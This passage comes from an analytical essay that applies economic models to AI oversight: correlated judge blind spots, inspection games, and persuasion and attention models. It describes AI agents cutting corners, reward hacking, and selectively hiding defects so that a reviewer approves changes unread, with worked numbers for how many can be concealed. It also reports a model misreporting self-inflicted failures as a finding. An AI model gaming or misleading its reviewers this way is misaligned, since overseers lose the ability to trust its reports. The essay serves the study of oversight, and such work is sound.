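A rubric at least lets anyone see what the overseer is supposed to check, including whether security is on the list, whereas an engineer's habits are private. But the rubric in *TASTE* shows that writing an instruction down doesn't ensure that the judge follows it.

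Adding up item scores can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a rubric for code changes has ten equally weighted items, one of which concerns security. A change with a vulnerability can still score 90%. If the secure version is longer and fails the items on brevity and clarity, it scores 80%, so the vulnerable version ranks higher even though the judge correctly identified the vulnerability.

Epoch's scores show the problem with averages. The leading models in its October round met 65% of the rubric items on average, but Hong and colleagues write that the work on every one of those tasks would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for employees either. Hong and colleagues suspect that the October models did better on easier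 items, such as suggesting promising research directions, than on harder ones, such as turning those directions into workable experiments.

One of those experiments shows why the wording of an item matters. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report would have passed an item that only required it to state a key finding. To catch the error, someone had to think to check whether the setup had caused the failures.

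The biggest difference between a fixed rubric and a good human reviewer is that the reviewer can notice a problem nobody anticipated. A longer rubric narrows this gap, but each item adds computation to every verdict, and the developer still has to think of the item first.

### Two judges with the same blind spot

How much a second judge helps depends on how often both judges miss the same defects. Suppose each judge misses 20% of defects, and the developer rejects any output that either one flags. If their misses are independent, only 4% of defects (0.2 × 0.2) get through. If they always miss the same defects, the second judge adds expense, but 20% still get through.

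Most pairs of judges will fall somewhere between. If each misses a share $m$ of defects and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

When $m$ is 0.2, this equals 4% plus 16% times the correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, 12% of defects get through, three times as many as with independent judges.

More judges don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose no available judge can see 10% of defects, and each judge independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each judge then misses 20% overall, and adding judges can't bring their combined miss rate below 10%.

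| Number of judges | Defects missed if errors are independent | Defects missed with a 10% shared blind spot | Defects missed if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

The second judge helps here, but later ones add almost nothing and raise more false alarms. If each judge independently flags 10% of sound changes by mistake, two judges together flag 19% of them and five flag 41%.

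Real judges share biases even when different companies build them. In the formatting test, the judges compared the same 30 pairs of responses, so if one chose markdown in 97% of pairs and another in 73%, both must have chosen it in at least 70%. On a panel, their agreement would look like that of independent experts, even though the responses differed only in layout.

A judge built from the same model it oversees may miss that model's quirks. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, which are models trained to interpret another model's internal activity. The researchers gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then trained an oracle from each. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. Twenty models trained to hold secret words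 showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that an overseer can inherit a blind spot from the model it is built on, although the researchers planted these quirks and natural ones may be weaker. It doesn't give a value for the correlation in the formula. A developer could estimate that by running two judges on outputs with known defects and measuring how often the second misses a defect that the first missed. If each judge misses 20% of the defects, but the second misses 60% of those the first missed, the correlation is one half.

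## How effort moves away from what is not checked

An engineer who carelessly reviews an AI agent's code may end up with more defects, because an agent trained on the engineer's verdicts can change how it works. The defect rate and the checking therefore depend on each other. A radiologist who reads scans carelessly, by contrast, doesn't cause more tumors. The simplest model of this mutual dependence is the inspection game.

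### The inspection game

Suppose a coding agent can do a task properly or cut a corner, and the engineer can check the work or skip the check. If the agent cuts a corner, it gains 1 when the engineer doesn't check and loses 4 when the engineer does. Checking lowers the engineer's payoff by 1 but prevents a loss of 10 if the agent has cut a corner. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

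| | Engineer checks | Engineer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does the task properly | Agent 0, engineer −1 | Agent 0, engineer 0 |
| Agent cuts a corner | Agent −4, engineer −1 | Agent +1, engineer −10 |

If the engineer always checked, the agent would never cut corners, so the engineer would have no reason to keep checking. But if the engineer stopped checking entirely, the agent would always cut corners, and checking would be worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one where both choose at random between their two options, which each will do only if both options are equally good for them.

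Let $c$ be the share of tasks that the engineer checks. Cutting a corner earns the agent $(1-c) - 4c$ on average, and doing the task properly earns 0. These are equal when

$$1 - 5c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 0.2.$$

Let $v$ be the share of tasks on which the agent cuts a corner. Checking lowers the engineer's payoff by 1, and skipping the check lowers it by $10v$ on average, so the engineer is indifferent when $v = 0.1$. The engineer therefore checks 20% of the time, and the agent cuts corners 10% of the time.

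The agent's payoffs determine how often the engineer checks, and the engineer's payoffs determine how often the agent cuts corners.

| Version of the game | Tasks checked | Tasks with a cut corner | Tasks with a cut corner that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Checking costs 2 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Penalty of 9 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Missed violation costs 20 | 20% | 5% | 4% |

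If checking takes the engineer twice as much effort, the agent cuts corners twice as often. A harsher penalty lets the engineer check less but doesn't reduce violations, so slightly more of them go uncaught. The engineer is no better off, because the effort saved on checks exactly offsets the extra damage.

The engineer in the earlier approve-or-reject example can read a change more or less closely, rather than choosing between a full check and none. Suppose all defects are cut corners and the agent faces the same gain of 1 and penalty of 4. The agent breaks even when 80% of its defects get through. With an attention cost of 5, that happens at a defect rate of 3.3%, just above the 2.8% at which the engineer stops reading. Raising the attention cost to 6 increases the defect rate to 4.1%. If the attention cost stays at 5, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 lowers the defect rate only to 3.0%,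 and no penalty could bring it below the 2.8% cutoff.

A trained model doesn't have to work any of this out. If cutting corners earns more reward on average, training makes it more common until the engineer notices and checks more. The rates of corner-cutting and checking may then keep rising and falling in response to each other instead of settling down, especially if the developer retrains the model only occasionally.

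### An overseer who can commit

The engineer does much better by fixing a checking policy in advance and keeping to it. Suppose the engineer commits to checking a random 21% of tasks, and the agent learns this. Cutting corners now loses the agent 0.05 on average, so it does every task properly. The engineer's average loss is 0.21 per task, compared with 1 in the original game. A harsher penalty also helps here, because with a penalty of 9 the engineer needs to check only slightly more than 10% of tasks.

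The policy is hard to keep, however, because the checks never find anything. An engineer who sees this will be tempted to stop checking, and if the agent can learn that the checks have stopped, the engineer and the agent are back in the original game. An overseer who sensibly checks less when defects are rare can therefore do worse than one who follows a rule. Random audits are one practical way to follow such a rule.

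### Several tasks at once

An agent can also shift effort from one aspect of its work to another. In the standard analysis, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop things such as curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what was on the test. A factory that pays by the piece has the same problem if it can count the pieces but can't easily judge their quality. Even if it can judge quality, workers may still neglect the machines.

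Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the agent's burden depends only on total effort, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. They show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it for effort. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well.

A fixed wage makes sense only if people will do a reasonable job without being paid for results. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to leave some aspect of the work out of the reward and rely on the model's existing habits. If a model already writes fairly secure code, a weaker reward for passing tests might protect security better than a stronger one.

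Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give strong incentives only in the first. A developer could similarly train one model hard on passing tests and use a different model, trained with less pressure, to look for vulnerabilities.

### Dividing an attention budget

Holmstrom and Milgrom take the difficulty of measuring each task as given. In *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Gil and Mondria (2008) let the manager choose that difficulty by dividing a fixed amount of attention between two tasks. The more attention the manager gives a task, the more precisely the manager can measure the effort put into it.

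In a simple case of their model, a unit of effort produces a unit of output, and effort $t$ costs the agent $t^2/2$. The manager pays for measured performance. Noise in the measurement makes the agent's pay risky, and the manager has to compensate the agent for the risk. If the agent's risk aversion is 1 and precision is the square of the attention $a$, the total surplus from a task is

$$t - \frac{t^2}{2} - \frac{t^2}{2a^2}.$$

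The manager gets the highest surplus by setting the pay so that the agent chooses

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + 1/a^2},$$

and the surplus is then half of $t$.

| Attention budget | Effort if one task gets all of it | Total surplus | Effort if the tasks share it equally | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.94 and 0 | 0.47 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 |

With a budget of 1, the manager should watch one task and abandon the other, even though the two tasks are equally valuable and equally hard to watch. With a budget of 4, the manager should split it equally between them. The best choice changes at a budget of about 1.4.

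A manager short of attention gives up on one task here because halving the attention given to a task cuts the precision of its measurement to a quarter. Splitting a small budget would therefore leave two measurements too noisy to base much pay on. Tracing how data flows through a program may be like this, since an engineer who gets halfway may know hardly more about its security than one who never started. If precision rose only in proportion to attention, an equal split would be better even with a budget of 1.

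Under the earlier rule, an overseer ignores an aspect if it has too little at stake or too little uncertainty. In Gil and Mondria's model, however, the manager can ignore a task that is just as important and uncertain as the one that gets all the attention. The pay for the ignored task then falls to zero, because its measurement is pure noise. Gil and Mondria point out that this depends on their assumption that a manager who ignores a task learns nothing about it. If the manager still measured it with some minimum precision, the task would keep a weak incentive.

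The result also changes if the tasks depend on each other. When output is the product of the two tasks' contributions, work on one is worthless without the other, and an equal split is always best. An engineer who considers insecure code worthless, however many tests it passes, has good reason to check both security and test results.

Risk aversion is the part of this model that applies least well to AI. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so noisy scores don't require compensation. Noise does slow learning, which could have a similar effect when training is short. But a long enough training run averages the noise out, and then it matters only whether the average score depends on the aspect at all.

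### Checking where the temptation is

In *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, Li and Yang (2020) model an employer who sorts performance data into ratings, pays more for ratings that carry more information, and ties wages to the ratings. They prove that the employer should spend more on assessing a task when the worker is more tempted to shirk it. A manager with limited attention might instead be inclined to check whatever is easiest to measure.

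Li and Yang use the example of a cashier who has to scan items and be warm to customers. Suppose better scanners make it easier to measure how well the cashier scans. In their simulation, the employer should respond by shifting resources from analyzing scanner data to analyzing customer feedback. The cashier is now more afraid to neglect scanning, so the remaining temptation is to be cold to customers. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose team improves its automated tests should spend the time saved on security.

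In Li and Yang's model, the employer checks to keep the agent working hard, whereas the rational overseer described earlier attends to what varies. Under the best contract, the agent works hard on both tasks, so its effort doesn't vary. An employer who judged the checks by how often they uncovered shirking would therefore drop them, which is why the model has the employer commit to the ratings and wages before the agent chooses how hard to work.

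### When neglect sustains itself

Without commitment, an overseer's low expectations can turn out to be right because the overseer acts on them. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) shows how this can happen to workers who start out identical. An employer has to promote one of two workers, Michael or Wendy. Each has an 80% chance of being productive after making an effort and a 60% chance otherwise. Promoting a productive worker adds 1 to the employer's payoff, and each nat of attention subtracts 0.3.

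If the employer expects only Michael to make an effort, the best policy is to promote him 98% of the time when he is more productive, 74% when he and Wendy are equally productive, and 9% when she is more productive. This policy favors Michael in a tie, which is the most common case, and saves the employer from having to distinguish ties from cases where he is more productive.

Under this policy, effort raises Michael's chance of promotion by about 10 percentage points and Wendy's by only about 6.5. (The paper gives 8.1 for Wendy, but that doesn't match its own formula and promotion rates.) If each worker values a promotion at 1 and avoiding the effort at 0.09, Michael makes the effort and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

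The same numbers also allow a fair outcome, and nothing about Michael or Wendy determines which outcome occurs. If the employer expected both workers to make an effort, it would treat them alike. Each would then gain about 9.3 points from effort, so both would make an effort.

Echenique and Li prove that the unequal outcome can persist only when attending to the workers is moderately difficult for the employer. Making attention easier can therefore create or end this kind of neglect, depending on how difficult it was at first. If attention is so difficult that equal treatment would leave both workers unmotivated, the employer may prefer the unequal outcome, since at least one worker makes an effort.

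The result depends on the workers competing for a single promotion. If the employer dealt with each worker separately, its preferred outcome would treat them equally. The model therefore fits companies choosing between AI systems better than it fits an engineer reviewing one. For example, if buyers compare coding agents mainly on tests, developers have little reason to invest in security, and buyers are then right to expect little from checking it. Echenique and Li describe a related two-task version in which workers invest in the skill that the employer looks for in people like them.

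### Objectives that leave something out

In the models so far, the overseer chooses how closely to look. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens when an AI system's objective leaves out some of the attributes a person cares about. Resources in their model are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute reduces another. The system keeps raising its score on the objective for as long as it can.

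They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space.

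Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement start at 3, and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18. If the objective contains only revenue and engagement, the system first uses up the spare capacity, which raises the total to about 19.5. It then raises revenue and engagement further by taking from diversity and well-being. If it takes equally from both, the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

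Optimizing an incomplete objective made things better at first, which would have pleased the designers. Things became worse than at the start only after further optimization.

A second theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push the total value below any level you choose. The result also requires, roughly, that ever larger gains in some attributes can't keep making up for ever larger losses in others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can, in theory, avoid this outcome by revising the objective while the system is running.

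One concern in the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, was whether the results apply to current real-world settings. The most doubtful assumption is that the system optimizes its objective completely. Developers usually stop training well before that, and the penalty for drifting also limits optimization. The theorem describes where a strong enough optimizer would end up, but a particular model may still be in the phase where everything is improving.

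### An index of distortion

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) try to predict which aspects of its work a model will neglect and by how much. They assume the model divides a fixed amount of effort among these aspects, guided partly by the reward and partly by goals it has absorbed from its developers.

Let $w_i$ be how much aspect $i$ really matters and $r_i$ how much the reward depends on it. Let $\gamma$ be the share of the model's behavior that follows the reward. The distortion index compares the weight that the model puts on an aspect with the weight it deserves:

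$$D_i = \gamma\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\gamma).$$

For an unchecked aspect, $r_i$ is zero and the index is $1-\gamma$, its lowest possible value. Wang and Huang prove that unchecked aspects get less effort than they should whenever both the best plan and the model give every aspect some effort.

Suppose tests, explanation and security matter equally, half of the coding agent's behavior follows the reward, and quality rises with the square root of effort.

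| Aspect | Reward weight | Distortion index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 1 | 1.0 | 29% | 33% |
| Explanation | 2 | 1.5 | 64% | 33% |
| Security | 0 | 0.5 | 7% | 33% |

Security loses most of its effort, as expected. But tests also lose some, even though the reward gives them the right weight. This happens because the reward overrates the explanation, which draws effort from everything else. The result contradicts one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, that a checked aspect gets too little effort only if its index is below 1. In this example, a checked aspect gets too little effort if its index is below about 1.08.

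Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate the index before releasing a model. Developers could find the reward weights by measuring how a reward model's score responds to each aspect, and the true weights by asking experts or users. The paper includes no experiments. Wang and Huang explain flattery and padded answers as aspects with too much reward weight, but people already knew about both problems, so explaining them is a weak test.

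### More tools, more to check

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain tools, such as a web browser, a database and an email account. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that can interact. An agent might use the database correctly and the email account correctly but email the wrong data. If every pair interacts, $T$ tools create at least

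$$T + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

aspects. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, so unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the share of aspects that anyone checks shrinks toward zero.

Wang and Huang conclude that neglect must get worse without limit, but this doesn't follow from the shrinking share alone. Suppose evaluators can check two aspects per tool, all aspects matter equally, and the other assumptions match those in the last example. The table shows how much quality the agent loses compared with the best use of its effort.

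| Tools | Aspects | Share checked | Quality lost if each checked aspect keeps the same reward weight | Quality lost if the total reward weight keeps pace with the number of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 67% | 4% | 6% |
| 20 | 210 | 19% | 5% | 30% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4% | 2% | 62% |

As evaluators check fewer aspects, the loss eventually shrinks if each checked aspect keeps the same reward weight, because a reward that covers almost nothing hardly affects where the agent puts its effort. The agent then mostly follows the goals it has already learned. The loss grows only if the full reward weight is concentrated on the few aspects that evaluators still check. This second case may be closer to real training, where developers often rescale rewards so that the pressure on the model stays about the same.

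One objection is that a single end-to-end test can cover many interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. But a single score can depend on many aspects of the agent's behavior. If a test fails whenever the agent emails the wrong data or corrupts the database, both mistakes lower the reward, even though the score doesn't show which one occurred. Reinforcement learning usually combines everything into a single number anyway, so how many aspects affect that number, and by how much, matters more than how many separate scores there are.

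Counting aspects also treats them as equally important. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 pairs of tools, but probably only a few pairs can do serious harm, and evaluators can check those first.

### Do these assumptions fit AI systems?

Most of these models assume that effort is limited, so more effort on one aspect means less on another. A coding agent does have limits, such as how much text it can generate and how long a change the engineer will accept. But some improvements don't make anything else worse, and a more capable agent may write code that is both better tested and more secure.

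The argument holds even if total effort isn't fixed. In Gil and Mondria's model, effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, but the agent still puts no effort into the unwatched task because it has no reason to. That model does require an agent that does only what it is paid for. A trained AI model also has habits from earlier training, which is why Wang and Huang allow for goals it has absorbed.

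The assumption that each aspect takes separate effort is more questionable. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study cases where one kind of effort improves several things an evaluator can see. In their example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both scores by studying, or can cheat on the test or copy the homework.

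Suppose an hour of cheating adds 1 to the test score, an hour of copying adds 1 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 0.6 to each. If the two scores count equally toward the grade, studying adds 0.6 and cheating or copying adds 0.5, so the student studies. If the test makes up 90% of the grade, cheating adds 0.9 and studying still adds 0.6, so the student cheats. Studying is the best choice only when the test counts for between 40% and 60% of the grade.

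If an hour of studying added only 0.4 to each score, no grading scheme could get the student to study, because half an hour of cheating and half an hour of copying would add 0.5 to each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage the desired effort unless the agent could raise the visible measures more by doing something else instead. They also show that if any reasonable scoring rule can encourage that effort, a simple weighted sum of the measures can too.

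An overseer can sometimes encourage an aspect of the work without checking it. Suppose that understanding a program helps a coding agent pass tests, explain its changes and avoid vulnerabilities. An engineer who checks the tests and the explanation, and gives both enough weight, may then also get more secure code. This fails if it is easier for the agent to make its work look good than to improve it, for example by passing the tests with special cases and writing a plausible explanation without understanding the program.

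Good habits might also carry over even when the aspects have little in common. A model rewarded for careful error handling might become more careful in general. Wang and Huang accept that such shared effort would reduce the distortion, but expect some neglect to remain wherever the overlap is imperfect. Bad habits could spread in the same way. Finding out how far either spreads in a real model requires experiments.

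### A simulation with learning agents

In *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022) used reinforcement learning to simulate workers and a manager who is penalized for using attention. In the simplest version, one manager sets pay according to one worker's output. As the penalty increased, pay varied less with output and the manager's profit fell. The worker was sometimes better off as a result.

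A second version had four workers with different abilities, which the manager couldn't see. The manager set each worker's hourly wage at every step, and the workers then chose their hours and effort. Output per hour was ability plus effort. The manager could pay separately to observe each worker's output and effort, and preferred to pay higher-ability workers more.

The two kinds of inattention had nearly opposite effects. When individual output was hard to observe, the manager paid higher wages on average and varied them less between workers. Profits fell, and the average worker gained while the most able workers lost.

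The workers worked harder when their effort was difficult to observe. Extra effort increased their output and made them look more able, which could raise their next wage. Less able workers had a reason to work harder to pass as more able ones, who then had to work harder to stay ahead. Because everyone worked harder, wages barely changed, and the manager got the extra output for almost no extra pay. The effect disappeared when individual output was also difficult to observe.

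This doesn't contradict the earlier models, because the unobserved effort still improved something the manager observed. An engineer doesn't need to see how hard an agent worked on security if the results of that work affect the verdict. The danger is in aspects where neither the work nor its results are visible. The simulated workers were small neural networks in an artificial economy, and a language model might not learn to signal its ability this way.

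In the simulation, the manager earned more when the workers' effort was hard to watch, so it would have done better to commit to never watching. Without that commitment, it watched when watching was easy, because knowing their effort helped it judge their ability and set better wages within any one run. It then lost the extra work they did when unwatched.

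## How agents choose what to show and what to conceal

An agent can also change what the overseer sees of its work without changing the work itself. A coding agent usually writes the description of its own code change, so it controls whether the engineer hears about a risky default setting, how much detail the description includes and what comes first. Economists model such choices as a game between a sender, who controls some information, and a receiver, who acts on it.

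The standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts a defendant only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor can design the investigation but can't lie about what it finds. The best design for the prosecutor implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half the people it implicates are then guilty, which just meets the judge's standard, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

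This judge takes in the findings without effort and has no way to look into the case independently. Most overseers differ on both counts.

### Telling the overseer just enough

In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) model a receiver who can investigate after hearing from the sender. The sender's information takes no attention to acquire, but investigating does. They prove that the sender loses nothing by telling the receiver enough to make investigating pointless, because the sender can supply whatever the receiver would have found.

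The engineer from the approve-or-reject example, who has an attention cost of 5, approves a change without reading it if the chance of a defect is at most 2.8%. Suppose 15% of changes are defective, and the agent can identify them and tries to get as many approvals as possible. It gives each change either a warning or an all-clear, and the engineer knows how often it gives each.

The agent's best policy is to give the all-clear to every sound change and to as many defective ones as it can without pushing their share of the all-clears above 2.8%. Since 85% of changes are sound, the share of changes that get the all-clear is

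$$a = \frac{0.85}{1-0.0276} \approx 0.874.$$

Out of every 1,000 changes, the agent warns the engineer about 126 of the 150 defective ones and keeps quiet about the other 24.

| Engineer's attention cost | Changes approved per 1,000 | Defects approved per 1,000 | Engineer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 852 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 874 | 24 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 897 | 47 | 0.38 |
| Can't check at all | 935 | 85 | 0 |

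The engineer reads no changes in any of these rows. The attention that reading requires still matters a great deal, because the agent has to be honest enough that the engineer chooses not to read. The approval log would look like pure rubber-stamping, but removing the engineer's ability to check would more than triple the defects that get through.

Even these self-serving warnings help the engineer. Without them, an engineer with an attention cost of 5 would approve only 306 changes, 8 of them defective, and earn an average of 0.05 after subtracting the effort of reading.

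The argument is weakest in assuming that the agent can commit to a reporting policy. If the engineer approves every all-clear unread, the agent can gain one more approval by hiding one more defect, and an agent that decides case by case would keep doing so until the all-clear meant nothing. Training has a similar effect when the engineer's habits change slowly, because every hidden defect that wins approval makes hiding more likely. A trained model could therefore hide well over 24 defects before the engineer noticed.

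Making checking easier always helps the engineer in this example, but Matysková and Montes show that it can do harm when there are more than two options. To adapt their example, suppose a new version of a program is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. The engineer can fully or partly roll it out, fully or partly roll it back, or do nothing. The engineer wants a full rollout if the new version is better and a full rollback if it is worse, while the agent prefers partial steps. The engineer loses 1 from a partial step in the right direction and 9 from a partial step in the wrong direction.

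If the engineer can't check, the agent's best report is right 87.5% of the time, which leaves just enough doubt that the engineer takes only a partial step. The engineer's average loss is then 2. If the engineer can check at an attention cost of 15, a report that accurate would prompt a check and perhaps a full step. The agent therefore lowers its report's accuracy to 84.4%, and the engineer's loss rises to about 2.25. The agent discloses everything only when the attention cost is much lower.

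### Simplifying and flooding

Reading what the agent wrote takes effort too. In Bloedel and Segal's *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (2019), the receiver spends effort on every unit of information taken in from the sender's messages, including any noise in them. The sender controls how detailed the messages are. Bloedel and Segal find that a sender who wants the same decisions as the receiver should keep messages simple, which focuses the receiver's attention and prevents mistakes. A sender who wants different decisions may do better with detailed messages, which exploit the receiver's inattention and cause mistakes.

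A small example shows how detail can do this. Suppose half of all changes are worth 1 to the engineer, a quarter are worth −1 and a quarter are worth −3, and the attention cost is 0.5. The agent labels every change truthfully, using either two labels (good and bad) or three (good, small problem and large problem). Matějka and McKay's formula gives the engineer's behavior.

| | Two labels | Three labels |
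|---|---|---|
| Good changes approved | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Small problems approved | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Large problems approved | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| All changes approved | 43.1% | 45.7% |
| Average value of decisions | 0.411 | 0.404 |

The three labels contain more information than the two, but with them the engineer approves nearly four times as many bad changes and makes slightly worse decisions overall. The engineer reads carefully when there are only two labels, because misreading "bad" causes an average loss of 2, but takes less care with the third label, "small problem", because misreading it causes a loss of only 1.

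An agent that wants approvals would use three labels, while someone who cared only about the quality of the engineer's decisions would use two. The engineer would prefer three, because the effort saved matters more to them than the small loss in quality. So an approval-seeking agent may provide the level of detail the engineer wants.

The later paper *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) describes a well-meaning sender's best policy as lumping together medium- and high-stakes cases while fully disclosing low-stakes ones. In *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, Bloedel explains that the sender gives a definite recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and otherwise lets the receiver work it out. Bloedel adds that a message's wording or layout can matter even when its content stays the same, depending on what makes the message hard to read.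 Layout has no effect under the entropy formula, so here too the formula probably understates an agent's influence.

Bloedel and Segal find that a well-meaning sender does best by disclosing everything rather than simplifying when only two states are possible, or when the receiver has a fixed amount of attention that the sender can't increase.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. Their receiver spends effort on learning about the world, not on deciphering messages, and can ignore any part of what the sender makes available. The sender wants the receiver to make good decisions but doesn't care how much effort they take. They prove that full disclosure is always best when there is only one issue to learn about, but not when there are several, because withholding some information can then keep the receiver's attention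 on what matters more.

Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management*, analyzes a teacher preparing a student for an exam on statements that are true, false or uncertain. When paying attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true or false statements as uncertain. When it takes more effort, the teacher should instead exaggerate by stressing only one side of some uncertain statements. In both cases the student scores better than with full disclosure. An agent that leaves things out of its summary may therefore be serving its overseer well, and the overseer can't tell from the omission alone whose interests the agent is serving.

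Some overseers decide only whether to open a report. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, models a receiver whose effort sets the chance of seeing the sender's message. A receiver who sees the message takes in all of it. The sender doesn't know how busy the receiver is or how good the news must be to persuade them. In the main case Dall'Ara solves, the sender reports bad news exactly and lumps all sufficiently good news together. When reading takes a little effort, the sender discloses more than when it takes none, because the receiver wouldn't open a report with too little in it.

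### Effort that improves only the rating

The senders above choose what to reveal about finished work, but an agent can also put effort into the evidence itself. Economists call this window dressing when it raises a rating without improving what the rating is supposed to measure. For example, a coding agent might add comments that make a change look carefully considered.

*Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models buyers who see a rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth. The buyers correctly anticipate how much window dressing agents do, so it doesn't fool them on average. But an agent that stopped would lose out, because buyers would still discount its rating as if it hadn't. All the agents therefore continue window dressing, even though the effort is wasted.

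Saeedi and Shourideh find that the best rating system may give the same grade to all the highest scores, or to all the lowest, depending on where in the range scores reflect real work more than superficial polish. For instance, if the top scores come mostly from polish, giving them all the same grade can remove the reward for it.

Many overseers don't discount polish the way the theory assumes buyers do on average. An AI judge that prefers markdown to identical plain text isn't discounting the formatting, and a reward model discounts polish only if the judgments it was trained on did. Without that discount, polish raises the score in full, so a model has more reason to produce it than the theory implies.

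### Doing what looks right

An agent that panders goes further and chooses the work itself for how it looks. Trombetta (2020), in *When the light shines too much*, models a politician who knows which policy the situation calls for and wants to be re-elected. Voters can pay attention to what the politician did and, separately, to what the situation called for. Trombetta's opening example is a wall on the border between the United States and Mexico. Voters can easily notice that a president insists on a wall, but finding out whether it would reduce illegal immigration or drug smuggling takes much more effort.

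Voters in the model use what they learn to decide whether to keep the politician. Knowing which policy the politician chose helps them decide, but knowing what the situation called for never changes their vote, so they don't look into it. A politician can then gain votes by choosing a popular policy that is wrong for the situation.

Voters would be better off if they could promise in advance to look into the situation, because politicians would then gain less from policies that are popular but mistaken. But by the election, the policy is already in place and voters no longer have enough reason to keep the promise. An engineer who commits to random checks that never find anything has the same problem. Reducing the effort that attention takes overall can even leave voters worse off, because they respond by watching the policy more closely.

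Some pandering does no harm. A politician with bad aims may do the right thing to win votes, and voters also encourage this when they watch which policy he chooses. An agent whose engineer likes to see input validation will add more of it, including where the program needs it. But the agent will also add validation where it does nothing, or guard the obvious entry point because the engineer will look there and leave a more dangerous one open.

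Devdariani and Hirsch's *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2022) models voters who can spend effort to learn a policy's consequences. They make the most effort in close races, and when learning takes moderate effort, they generally examine unpopular policies more than popular ones. This is sensible for each voter, but it makes mistakes easier to hide in popular policies.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

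Evidence that people adapt to gaps in attention is hard to get because it requires observing what happens when nobody is officially looking. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to do this. Many of the sites that measure fine particles in American air run only one day in six, since daily monitoring costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the monitoring schedule in advance, and counties that exceed the limits face penalties.

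Zou compared satellite readings around these sites from 2001 to 2013. On average, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean.

It is hard to think of anything else that varies on a six-day cycle and could explain the gap. There was no gap around sites that monitored every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor shut down for good. The satellite measures ground-level pollution imperfectly, because it takes one reading in the morning through the whole depth of the atmosphere, but this is true on both monitored and unmonitored days.

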